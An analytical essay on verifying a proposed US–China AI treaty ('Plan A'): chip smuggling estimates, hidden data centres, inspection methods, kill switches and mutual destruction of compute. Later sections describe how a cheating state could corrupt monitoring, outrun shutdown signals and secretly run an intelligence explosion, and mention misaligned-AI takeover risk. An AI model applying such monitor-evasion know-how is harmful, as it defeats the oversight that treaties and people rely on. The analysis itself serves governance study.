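The share of all progress that a covert project could use under total transparency depends heavily on how much progress comes from algorithms and data. The share would be about 56 per cent if they accounted for 80 per cent of progress instead of half, and about 21 per cent if they accounted for 20 per cent. This is why Plan A tries to hold back new algorithms and build more data centres instead.

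Holding back algorithmic improvements may be difficult. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one sceptic imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom joined because of environmental concerns about data centres, and before it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. The sceptic doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If that is right, everyone's methods improve faster than Plan A intends, and the hidden project can use most of the improvements without developing them itself.

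A sudden breakthrough would be worse than steady improvement. Another participant expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. By one common but very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so the project under the dam would already have the raw computing power of half a million brains and lack only the knowledge of how to use it as efficiently as brains do. AI 2040: Plan A expects most progress to keep depending on large numbers of chips. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements that don't rely on trust will become impossible.

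That participant wanted governments to restrict who may learn about new methods. This could delay a breakthrough, but it would do less to prevent cheating than it seems. As someone else pointed out, Chinese officials would be working in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, so both governments would learn any important secret. These two governments are also the most likely to cheat, because they are the best able to hide a large data centre.

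### Whether cheating is worthwhile

"AI 2040: Plan A" argues that a chance of under 10 per cent makes a covert project "not worth taking in the first place". That doesn't follow from the number alone, since a government may want a secret project as insurance even at such odds. Plan A's rules for declaring chips imply a price of about $10,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the chips for the project under the dam would cost $5 billion, which a great power could easily afford.

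The earlier payoff model can test the inference, with one change. A covert project can fail because rivals find it, or it can stay hidden and simply be too slow. In the second case the cheat still enjoys the agreement, so it has lost little except money. Let s be the chance of winning and c the chance of being caught. As before, victory is worth V, the deal C, and being caught P. Leaving aside the cost of the project, cheating pays when

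s(V − C) > c(C − P)

With the earlier values of 100 for victory, 50 for the deal and 20 for being caught, and a 10 per cent chance of winning, the expected gain from cheating is 5. Cheating then pays only if the chance of being caught is below about 17 per cent. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought espionage was more than 70 per cent likely to reveal a covert project. That estimate was for a stricter agreement, under which governments dismantle the chip industry, but at 70 per cent the expected loss is 21, about four times the expected gain. AI 2040: Plan A is therefore right when the stakes are ordinary.

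They are wrong if victory means a decisive strategic advantage worth 1,000. The expected gain is then 95, which outweighs the risk of being caught however high that risk is. With a 70 per cent chance of being caught, cheating becomes the better choice once victory is worth 260, about five times the value of the deal.

The risk of losing control of the AI reduces the incentive to cheat. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gives an unrestrained race only a 25 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. If a covert project faced the same odds and a takeover were worth −100, a victory worth 1,000 would be worth only 175 on average. The expected gain from cheating would then fall to 12.5, less than the expected loss of 21. A government that shares Lifland's fears would therefore keep the agreement even at very high stakes, but one that thinks its engineers can control the AI would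 not. Open research may add to that government's confidence, since its secret project could also use everyone's safety findings.

"AI 2040: Plan A" argues that a secret project would find it harder to gain a usable lead under Plan A than under a complete halt, because legal research would keep moving ahead of any small secret site. The sceptic about regulators replied that any cheat who did build a better AI could try to take over a few per cent of the huge data centres, robots and drones that would already exist. Without this equipment, the cheat would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice and bomb it. Both arguments seem sound, so Plan A would make a covert project less likely to get ahead, but a project that did get ahead could do more with its lead.

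### The benefit of slowing the rival

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "AI 2040: Plan A" overlooks what China gains from the agreement itself. The reader argued that joining the agreement while running a secret project is a win for China "no matter the outcome", because the deal slows American progress. Even if the project never produced anything, China would have lost little by running it.

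Most of this is a reason for China to sign, and it would get the same benefit, a slower America, if it signed and complied. The more China values that benefit, the more it stands to lose if inspectors find the project and the deal collapses. If the benefit raised the value of the deal from 50 to 70, a project with a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 70 per cent chance of being caught would look even worse, with an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of 35. A wish to slow America therefore gives China no extra reason to cheat once it has signed. The reader has still shown that Beijing might sign without meaning to comply, so its signature would be weak evidence of good faith.

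The objection is stronger if China can keep its gains from the deal after the deal collapses. Suppose inspectors find the secret project in 2036. Under Plan A, the newest data centres on both sides are then supposed to be destroyed, which would roughly restore the earlier balance of hardware. But Chinese companies would have spent six years reading American research, and the American lead in methods would be gone. China would therefore resume racing from a better position than it had in 2029.

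In the model, this raises P, the value of being caught. Suppose the deal is worth 50, victory is worth only twice as much, and a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of winning and the same 70 per cent chance of discovery. The project isn't worth starting if P is 20, but it is if P is above about 43. How high P would really be depends on what the United States did after discovering the project. If it bombed the dam or persuaded other countries to impose sanctions, China could end up far worse off than before it signed. If it merely announced that it was resuming the race, China would have lost very little by cheating.

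The United States has more to lose than China if the agreement collapses after several years of open research, because it would have given away its lead and could not get it back by catching China cheating. That may make Washington slow to declare a violation on uncertain evidence, and a government planning to cheat would count on this. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog assumed that China would break the rules in small ways and eventually withdraw. This reader saw the plan as a bet that the time gained for alignment work would still be worth giving up part of America's lead. On that view, the United States could tolerate a small secret project as long as the alignment research finished first.

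## How large a hidden AI project could be, and how fast it could be found

Plan A's estimates of hidden compute are guesses about an inspection system that does not exist yet. The closest real evidence comes from chip smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway, which gives some idea of how many chips can go missing despite a government's efforts to prevent it.

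### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for the total through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted from the legal supply chain. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI discounts these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have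 reached China. It then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected but allowing for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method starts with dealers in China, who can legally sell the chips and who advertise them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import their own. This gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI gives the first method more weight, but both distributions have long upper tails, which pull the combined median up to 660,000. The two results overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but both methods multiply a few known cases by a guess about the unknown ones.

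*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Some of these were older, weaker chips, so the figure is smaller in H100-equivalents. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
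|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for counting dealers. By Epoch AI's figures, smuggling tripled in a year.

### From smuggled chips to a secret project

Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third larger than the 500,000 H100-equivalents that Plan A gives the project under the dam. China may still be unable to equip such a project in secret. Smuggled chips are missing from American export records, but their owners may be running them in ordinary commercial data centres, with no reason to hide them from Chinese officials. If China joined an agreement and complied, inspectors could count these chips with the rest.

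Inspectors can also use records to work out what is missing. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Inspectors who find a gap like that know roughly how many chips to look for and whom to question, even if they don't know where the chips went.

The smuggled chips are also scattered among many buyers. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that in a race to the frontier, the compute one laboratory can bring together matters more than the national total. Developers can link chips in different places, but *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. A government could buy or seize the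 scattered chips and gather them in one building, but many people would have to take part.

The share of world compute matters too. In Plan A the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be 0.33 per cent of that. This is slightly more than the project under the dam has, and less than Plan A's median estimate of what China could divert. But the share shrinks only if smuggling grows more slowly than chip production. If smugglers continued to divert 3 per cent of all chips, China would have 6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by 2029, twelve times as many as the project under the dam.

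Enforcement against chip smugglers has been fairly weak. The American bureau that enforces the export rules had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for all its work, according to CNAS. Treaty inspectors would probably have more money, as well as access to factories and data centres, but a government can hide chips better than traders can. The smuggling figures are therefore a rough guide to how many chips might be unaccounted for on the first day of a deal, and a much weaker guide to how many would still be hidden after a year of inspections.

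### The size of site that inspectors could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored computers within the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think the first two are manageable, because inspectors can switch off a suspicious data centre and so few companies make advanced chips that governments could halt production. Neither power helps inspectors find undeclared chips in a building they don't know about.

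From public information, Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites. It could name the owners of 15.7 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

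Kokotajlo sounds more confident in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), which puts about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres that owners could declare. Both figures can be right, because an owner can declare a site that outsiders would struggle to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers look for data centres using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, but a foreign government running a secret project would not publish the permits.

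Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission because the computers produce a lot of heat and need visible cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a shipping container.

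These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The project under the dam is five times the upper end of that range, and at the H100's power efficiency it would draw about 500 megawatts. Their analysis therefore supports Plan A's claim that such a project would be hard to hide, but it gives less assurance that a project a tenth of the size would be found. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

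How much a small hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but would need about eight years to perform 10²⁷. The 2025 proposal for a global halt would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷. A stricter agreement leaves less room for dangerous work at declared sites, but its inspectors have to find much smaller hidden sites.

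### How quickly each method could work

An agreement can hold only if rivals can detect a breakout and respond before it succeeds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking what declared computers are doing and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Methods that quickly check declared computers often don't help rule out undeclared ones. Nobody has timed these methods under a real AI treaty, so the times in this table are rough inferences from how each method works.

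| Method | What it can reveal | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden work on monitored chips | Minutes to days |
| Devices attached to the chips | Forbidden work on monitored chips | Hours to weeks |
| Inspectors who work at a site | Forbidden work at a declared site | Days to weeks |
| Chip tracking | Chips missing from the records | Weeks to months |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Months, perhaps during construction |
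| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything a participant knows | Days to years |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Weeks to years |

Security features inside a chip could keep a record of its work for inspectors to check. Devices attached to the chips could read the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the declared work accounts for all the measured activity.

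Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and attached devices until engineers solve a long list of problems, while whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little preparation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years. The fastest methods would therefore probably be unavailable in a deal's first months, when each side knows least about what the other has hidden.

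*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and inspectors could begin at once by counting chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. Tracking can also give warning before a hidden site starts operating. It works less well for chips already in circulation when the agreement begins. For those, satellite imagery, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, offers a partial check that doesn't depend on what companies report about their sites.

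Slow detection can be enough to catch a slow project. Suppose that spies and whistleblowers have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site in any year. A project that needs ten years would have only an 11 per cent chance of staying secret throughout (0.8¹⁰), while one that needs two years would have a 64 per cent chance. A covert project is therefore much more dangerous if AI can already do most of the research when the deal begins, because the project would take less time.

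### Auditors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja think the human inspectors they propose could start before better devices are available, because AI companies already log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would need little more than permission to read these records. They could use AI to search the logs, find the jobs that use the most compute and check whether any involve forbidden research.

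Auditors could also enforce rules that can't be enforced by measuring power use. These rules could limit how long AI agents work without a human, bar AI systems from starting training runs by themselves, or allow companies to train models further in medicine but not in general programming. Choussat and Khoja think such inspections could support many years of delay while engineers develop better tools.

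This is convincing for declared sites. A large forbidden training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and many employees would know about it. The main drawback is that inspections expose secrets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies leak so badly that rival states can steal their methods anyway. They may be right about present security, but stolen secrets can arrive late or incomplete. A government with a covert project would still gain a lot from inspectors who could legally read its rival's code every day.

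Auditors still see only declared sites, so an extra auditor in a company's main office would not find processors hidden elsewhere. If inspectors can't find hidden facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten write, an agreement covers "only the compute that actors choose to show". Choussat and Khoja propose comparing declared compute with the chipmakers' records. This is a sensible check, but the Megaspeed case, with its 50,000 missing processors, suggests that a buyer's actual stock may differ greatly from the sales record.

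The auditors might help indirectly by reading a company's staff records. A secret project needs experienced researchers, and the auditors could notice if a dozen of the company's best people left for jobs that nobody could describe. This method would work only as long as the project needed human researchers.

### Why research is harder to find than hardware

An agreement that limits chips but not research would weaken as methods improved, so some proposals restrict both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with a research ban. Twelve of them, such as automated code review, resident auditors and advance registration of research plans, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Only eight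 address covert projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and international search warrants.

Covert research is hard to find because it can need so little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the technical advances behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, and such a cluster is more than a thousand times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably detect. Counting algorithms doesn't help much either, since people can easily copy and share them, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

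A new method that works in small experiments is still far from a breakout, because many such methods fail in large ones and researchers need far more compute to find out which. A cheat with a few hidden chips would therefore want to do the final training in a large declared data centre. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs there and look for new, unreported methods. This would make small-scale cheating much less useful, but it would not stop a government with enough hidden chips to do the training itself.

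Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding covert projects, and defectors did eventually expose Biopreparat. An AI agreement could reward informants, as an American programme for reporting financial fraud does. That programme pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Short-notice inspections have a less encouraging history. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

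All detection methods that rely on informants depend on people knowing about the project. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers now have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Once AI systems can do the research, a covert project will need compute but hardly any researchers. It could then move faster, and fewer people would know enough to report it.

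### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build an AI system of a given capability, so the smallest project that could violate an agreement shrinks even if no one makes another chip. Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute threshold at which a verification method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For satellite monitoring of sites that nobody has tried to hide, this threshold is around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

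Suppose a dangerous project would need 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of a deal. If better methods halved that number every year, it would fall to 10,000 in 5.6 years. The same fall would take 3.8 years if the number halved every eight months, and 11.3 years if it halved every two years. Plan A has to last about ten years, so satellites could become inadequate long before it ends or remain useful throughout, depending on how fast methods improve, which nobody can predict.

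Better methods also make errors in the first chip count more serious. Suppose a hidden project lost a tenth of its chips each year and could not replace them, while the compute needed for a given result halved each year. The remaining chips could still do 80 per cent more each year, and after five years they could do about nineteen times as much as the full stock did at the start. One reply that thezvi collected puts a covert project's compute at about a thirtieth of what leading labs had before the deal. If the compute needed halved every year and all the chips still worked, then after about five years the project could match what those labs could do then.

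That could give the cheater a lead under a complete halt, but not necessarily under Plan A, where legal research keeps advancing. In either case, the danger of losing control of the hidden AI would grow with its capability, even if it never overtook the legal AIs.

Very efficient training methods would eventually make it pointless to track only specialised chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, more than any government could use secretly. With methods ten times as efficient, the share would be 0.5 to 1 per cent. Plan A's response to rapid growth in consumer hardware would be to cap production or require chips that can't train AI, which means regulating a much larger industry.

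Governments could delay all this by restricting research. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, even 10 per cent would stretch those 5.6 years to 56. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since covert projects would account for some of the remaining effort and might have AI systems to do the research.

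The parties could also lower the compute limit as methods improved, but each reduction would give inspectors more places to search. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about that much power.

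## Leaving the agreement: withdrawal and the destruction of computers

Hidden computers are hard to find, but legal ones could become more dangerous. Under Plan A, declared data centres grow until they have far more computing power than a cheat could hide. If the agreement ended, their owners could use all of it to race for superintelligence. Plan A puts the chance that such a deal collapses or seriously decays within ten years at about 50 per cent, so it also plans for the deal's end. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes the aim as making progress reversible, meaning that if the deal fails, each side should end up roughly where it was before.

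### Plan A's arranged exit

While the deal lasts, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Neither could easily defend them, because Chinese troops could drive into Mongolia and American troops into Canada. American chips work only while they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same messages from the United States. Each country also keeps a reserve of computers in "cold storage" that its rival cannot destroy. This reserve is about as large as the country's whole stock before the deal.

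A breakdown would go roughly like this:

1. One government decides that the other has broken the deal, and stops sending "continue" messages. The other side's chips stop working, and it presumably responds in the same way.
2. The governments use kill switches to destroy each other's new data centres.
3. If the switches fail, each government sends troops to seize the sites near its border. The owners wreck their own machines rather than let the enemy have them.
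4. Both countries take their reserves out of storage and continue with about as much compute as they had before the deal.

Kokotajlo explained the switches and the swapped sites in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He called the swap a "very dumb, non-technical mechanism" for anyone who suspects that a switch could be sabotaged. He said Plan A could do without these measures but would be riskier. Without them, two governments that no longer trusted each other might fire missiles at each other's data centres, which could start a world war. The sites have to be close to the rival because, if they were across an ocean, the rival might have to fight a war to reach them or might decide not to bother.

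The reserves bring back the old balance of hardware, which was much more favourable to the United States.

| Share of world compute | Under the deal in 2040 | In reserve after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Other countries | 45% | 12% |

The United States would go from less than twice China's compute to ten times as much. But China would keep what it had learned from American research. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that China would probably have caught up in chip technology too. With its industrial strength, China might rebuild faster than the United States.

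The host countries have interests of their own. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states. One sceptic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada is chosen because the United States could easily attack them there. Mowshowitz thinks this part of the problem is not especially hard if the economics work. The data centres would also need a great deal of electricity. Mongolia's power stations have a capacity of roughly 2 gigawatts, enough for about two million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

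### How much faster the next race would be

The exit has to be this drastic because of the compute overhang. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres. Forethought compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study the fire.

Forethought takes its growth figures from Plan A's supplement. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year until 2033, for a total of 2.1 orders, or roughly 100-fold, over three years. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 orders add another 1.9, bringing compute in 2040 to roughly 10,000 times its 2030 level. Forethought also reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, a 100-fold increase makes it about 25 times as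 fast, and a 10,000-fold increase about 625 times.

Kokotajlo gave a lower figure in the Lawfare interview, guessing that ten times the compute would make research about three times faster. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken one year with the compute of 2030.

| Compute compared with 2030 | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Three times faster per tenfold increase |
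|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 times | 73 days | 4 months |
| 100 times (2033) | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Both factors are guesses, and extending either across four tenfold increases is speculative. Some experiments may take a minimum time however many computers are available, so the 14 hours in particular could be far too short. The starting point of one year could also be too long. Kokotajlo allows for an explosion that takes only a few months, and if it took three, every figure in the table would fall to a quarter of its current value.

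A cheat would also not need all the world's computers. With 1 per cent of the 2040 stock, a project would have 100 times as much compute as the whole world had in 2030. By Forethought's arithmetic, it could finish in about two weeks. The legal data centres are therefore a more serious problem than the project under the dam, which had 0.25 per cent of a much smaller stock. It also means that the number of companies and countries able to attempt a very fast explosion keeps growing through the 2030s.

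Software adds to the overhang because the participating governments can ban the use of published algorithms that they consider too dangerous. A government that left the agreement could start using the banned algorithms and improve its AI almost at once. Destroying data centres would not reduce this part of the overhang.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. If instead a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, Plan A would have supplied the missing compute, and a failed agreement could be much more dangerous than none.

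### Detecting and stopping a breakout in time

Satellite images and chip tracking would be far too slow for these races. Suppose monitors attached to the chips raise the alarm within a day, leaders take two days to decide, and the kill switches work immediately. This three-day response would be fast enough in 2033 by either factor. In 2040, it would leave a day and a half to spare by Kokotajlo's figure, but by Forethought's it would come more than two days after the explosion had finished.

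A breakout could fail even after producing superintelligence, because rivals could still destroy the computers it ran on. But the cheating government would have prepared for that. In the strategy Forethought describes, the government first corrupts the monitoring system, then secretly starts an intelligence explosion in its declared data centres. It continually copies the improved models and research findings to a safe place. If a rival finds out and destroys the data centres, the government begins the next race with much better AI.

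This is why Forethought's first doubt is about detection. Monitors would have to withstand attacks by a state that could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for their weaknesses. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with such attacks, but admits that the rule would be awkward to write because engineers also need to look for weaknesses to strengthen the monitors.

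Its second doubt is whether the rival could destroy the computers quickly enough. The cheat might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and it could use its new AI to disrupt the rival's armed forces while its own troops flew in to defend the sites. A ban on American forces in or near Mongolia, and on Chinese forces in or near Canada, would make it harder to get those troops there in time. If each "continue" message let a chip run for 24 hours, a cheat could also complete a 14-hour intelligence explosion after its rival had stopped sending them. Hourly messages would prevent this, but a fault in the communications link could then shut down much of a country's economy.

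A third AI power would complicate the placement of data centres. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then stop a European breakout only if China acted against the data centres within its reach, and Forethought warns that China and Europe might decide to break out together.

### Whether the betrayed side would destroy anything

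Forethought is most worried that a government able to destroy its rival's computers would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because the United States won't attack Russia if it expects Russia to attack in return. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect a country that cheated, so the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. If the United States broke the deal, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would expect to lose its own.

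A country that withdrew would lose much more than its data centres. If it kept its chip factories, it could soon replace the computers, and if it kept its robots, it could soon replace the factories, so both would have to be destroyed too. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all the parties monitor. Forethought adds that each superpower's zones would be located where the other could destroy them, and that by the later years the zones would hold most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that any government would go through with this, and points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against American controls on its chip exports, where far less money was at stake.

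China would have a further reason to hesitate, because destruction would cut its compute from more than half of America's to a tenth, while the Americans might already have saved their improved models. If China cheated, the United States would have less reason to hesitate, because destruction would restore its hardware advantage. America's threat is therefore more believable than China's, but China needs a believable threat to deter American cheating.

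A variation on the earlier payoff model shows what would make a betrayed government act. As before, victory is worth 100 and an AI takeover −100, and defeat is worth nothing. Suppose the government values its position after the destruction at −20, and has a 30 per cent chance of winning a race from behind if humans stay in control. With a chance q of an AI takeover, racing is worth

30(1 − q) − 100q

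This falls below −20 only when q is above about 38 per cent. A government that thought the danger was smaller would leave the computers intact and race. If it valued defeat at −50, perhaps because it expected to lose its independence, the threshold would drop to about 16 per cent.

The threat is therefore believable only while each side thinks the other greatly fears a takeover or defeat. Forethought emphasises the fear of takeover and notes that presidents change and public support for a pause may fade. Fear of defeat might last longer, but it supports the threat only if destroying the data centres would prevent defeat. If the cheat has already saved a much better AI elsewhere, the victim could lose its economy and then still lose the race.

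Forethought tentatively proposes that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would deal with both hesitation and delay, but any false alarm would cause an economic catastrophe. Even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would add up to almost 10 per cent over a decade. A cheat might also learn how to trigger the system and blame its rival.

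The heavy losses from destruction do discourage people from using it for lesser purposes. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observes in thezvi's collection of reactions that Plan A would give between two and five governments the power to cause a "global compute winter". He prefers this to letting a few governments cut off anyone they dislike while exempting themselves. But some countries might lose more than others, and one that depended less on AI could gain from shutting everything down.

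### Disputes short of destruction

Governments would disagree about an agreement's rules far more often than they would break out of it. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, a critic objected that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's computers but has no procedure for settling an argument before it gets that far. One of its writers replied to the post.

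In the scenario, governments instead generally ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. In 2031, for example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it is in use. Such a system could be very valuable, but safety checks made before its release might no longer apply once it had learned new skills. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

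The critic argues that an agreement should replace this sort of contest with a more predictable procedure, as the World Trade Organization tries to do for trade disputes. Without one, governments may refuse to sign, since they would lose a growing part of their economies if a negotiation failed. The critic also doubts that the gap is accidental. A procedure that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

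In reply, the Plan A author said that the group had debated how much structure to include, thought it had made the right choice, and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. Until then, the author said, open research and the threat of destruction, with governments settling the rest case by case, would be better than the present situation.

That may be true, but a bargain can be better than an unrestrained race and still be too frightening to sign. The critic made this point in response and added that the danger signals would be unclear. Radar can show that an enemy has launched missiles, and each nuclear power knows that the other has such radar, but evidence of a forbidden intelligence explosion might consist of a disagreement among experts. A government would have to worry that its rival would misread such evidence, or that an unstable leader would use it as an excuse.

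The World Trade Organization also shows the limits of formal procedures. Its appeals court stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A procedure for AI disputes would last only as long as both superpowers found it useful.

Still, Plan A's equipment could support milder steps than Plan A describes. Because each chip needs permission to run, a government could withhold permission from a single data centre for a week while inspectors investigated. A treaty could require companies to suspend any disputed training run until both governments had approved it, and could allow each side a fixed number of such objections a year. The side that lost an argument would then lose some time and money, and the governments would have several steps to take between a telephone call and ending the agreement. These measures would not help with a 14-hour explosion,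 but they might prevent a quarrel about rules from leading to one.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In a list of the points that people remember about Plan A, thezvi presents mutually assured compute destruction as a version of an earlier idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, introduced that idea in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Under this idea, if any state makes an aggressive attempt at sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling its training runs and could go as far as bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers are already in this position, without a treaty.

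The main reason to doubt a threat under Plan A is that carrying it out would require a government to switch off its own computers. Sabotaging a rival doesn't require this. A government can also sabotage early and quietly, without having to prove a violation to anyone, although the rival may retaliate.

The lack of an agreement brings other problems. No one has said which projects would justify an attack, so a company's ordinary training run could look like a bid for dominance. The data centres are also on the owner's territory, where a missile strike might lead to nuclear war. Secret sabotage is less provocative, but it may deter nobody if the victim mistakes it for a software fault. Without inspectors in each other's data centres, states would depend on spies to tell them when to act.

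Sabotage also becomes less useful as compute grows, because an intelligence explosion would happen faster. Spies who need two months to learn of a project could warn their government in time if the explosion took a year, but not if it took two weeks. Without a treaty, nothing stops the stock of computers from growing, so deterrence by sabotage has much the same problem as Plan A. Its advantage is that the countries involved don't have to agree on anything first.

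### A treaty that keeps its hold on those who leave

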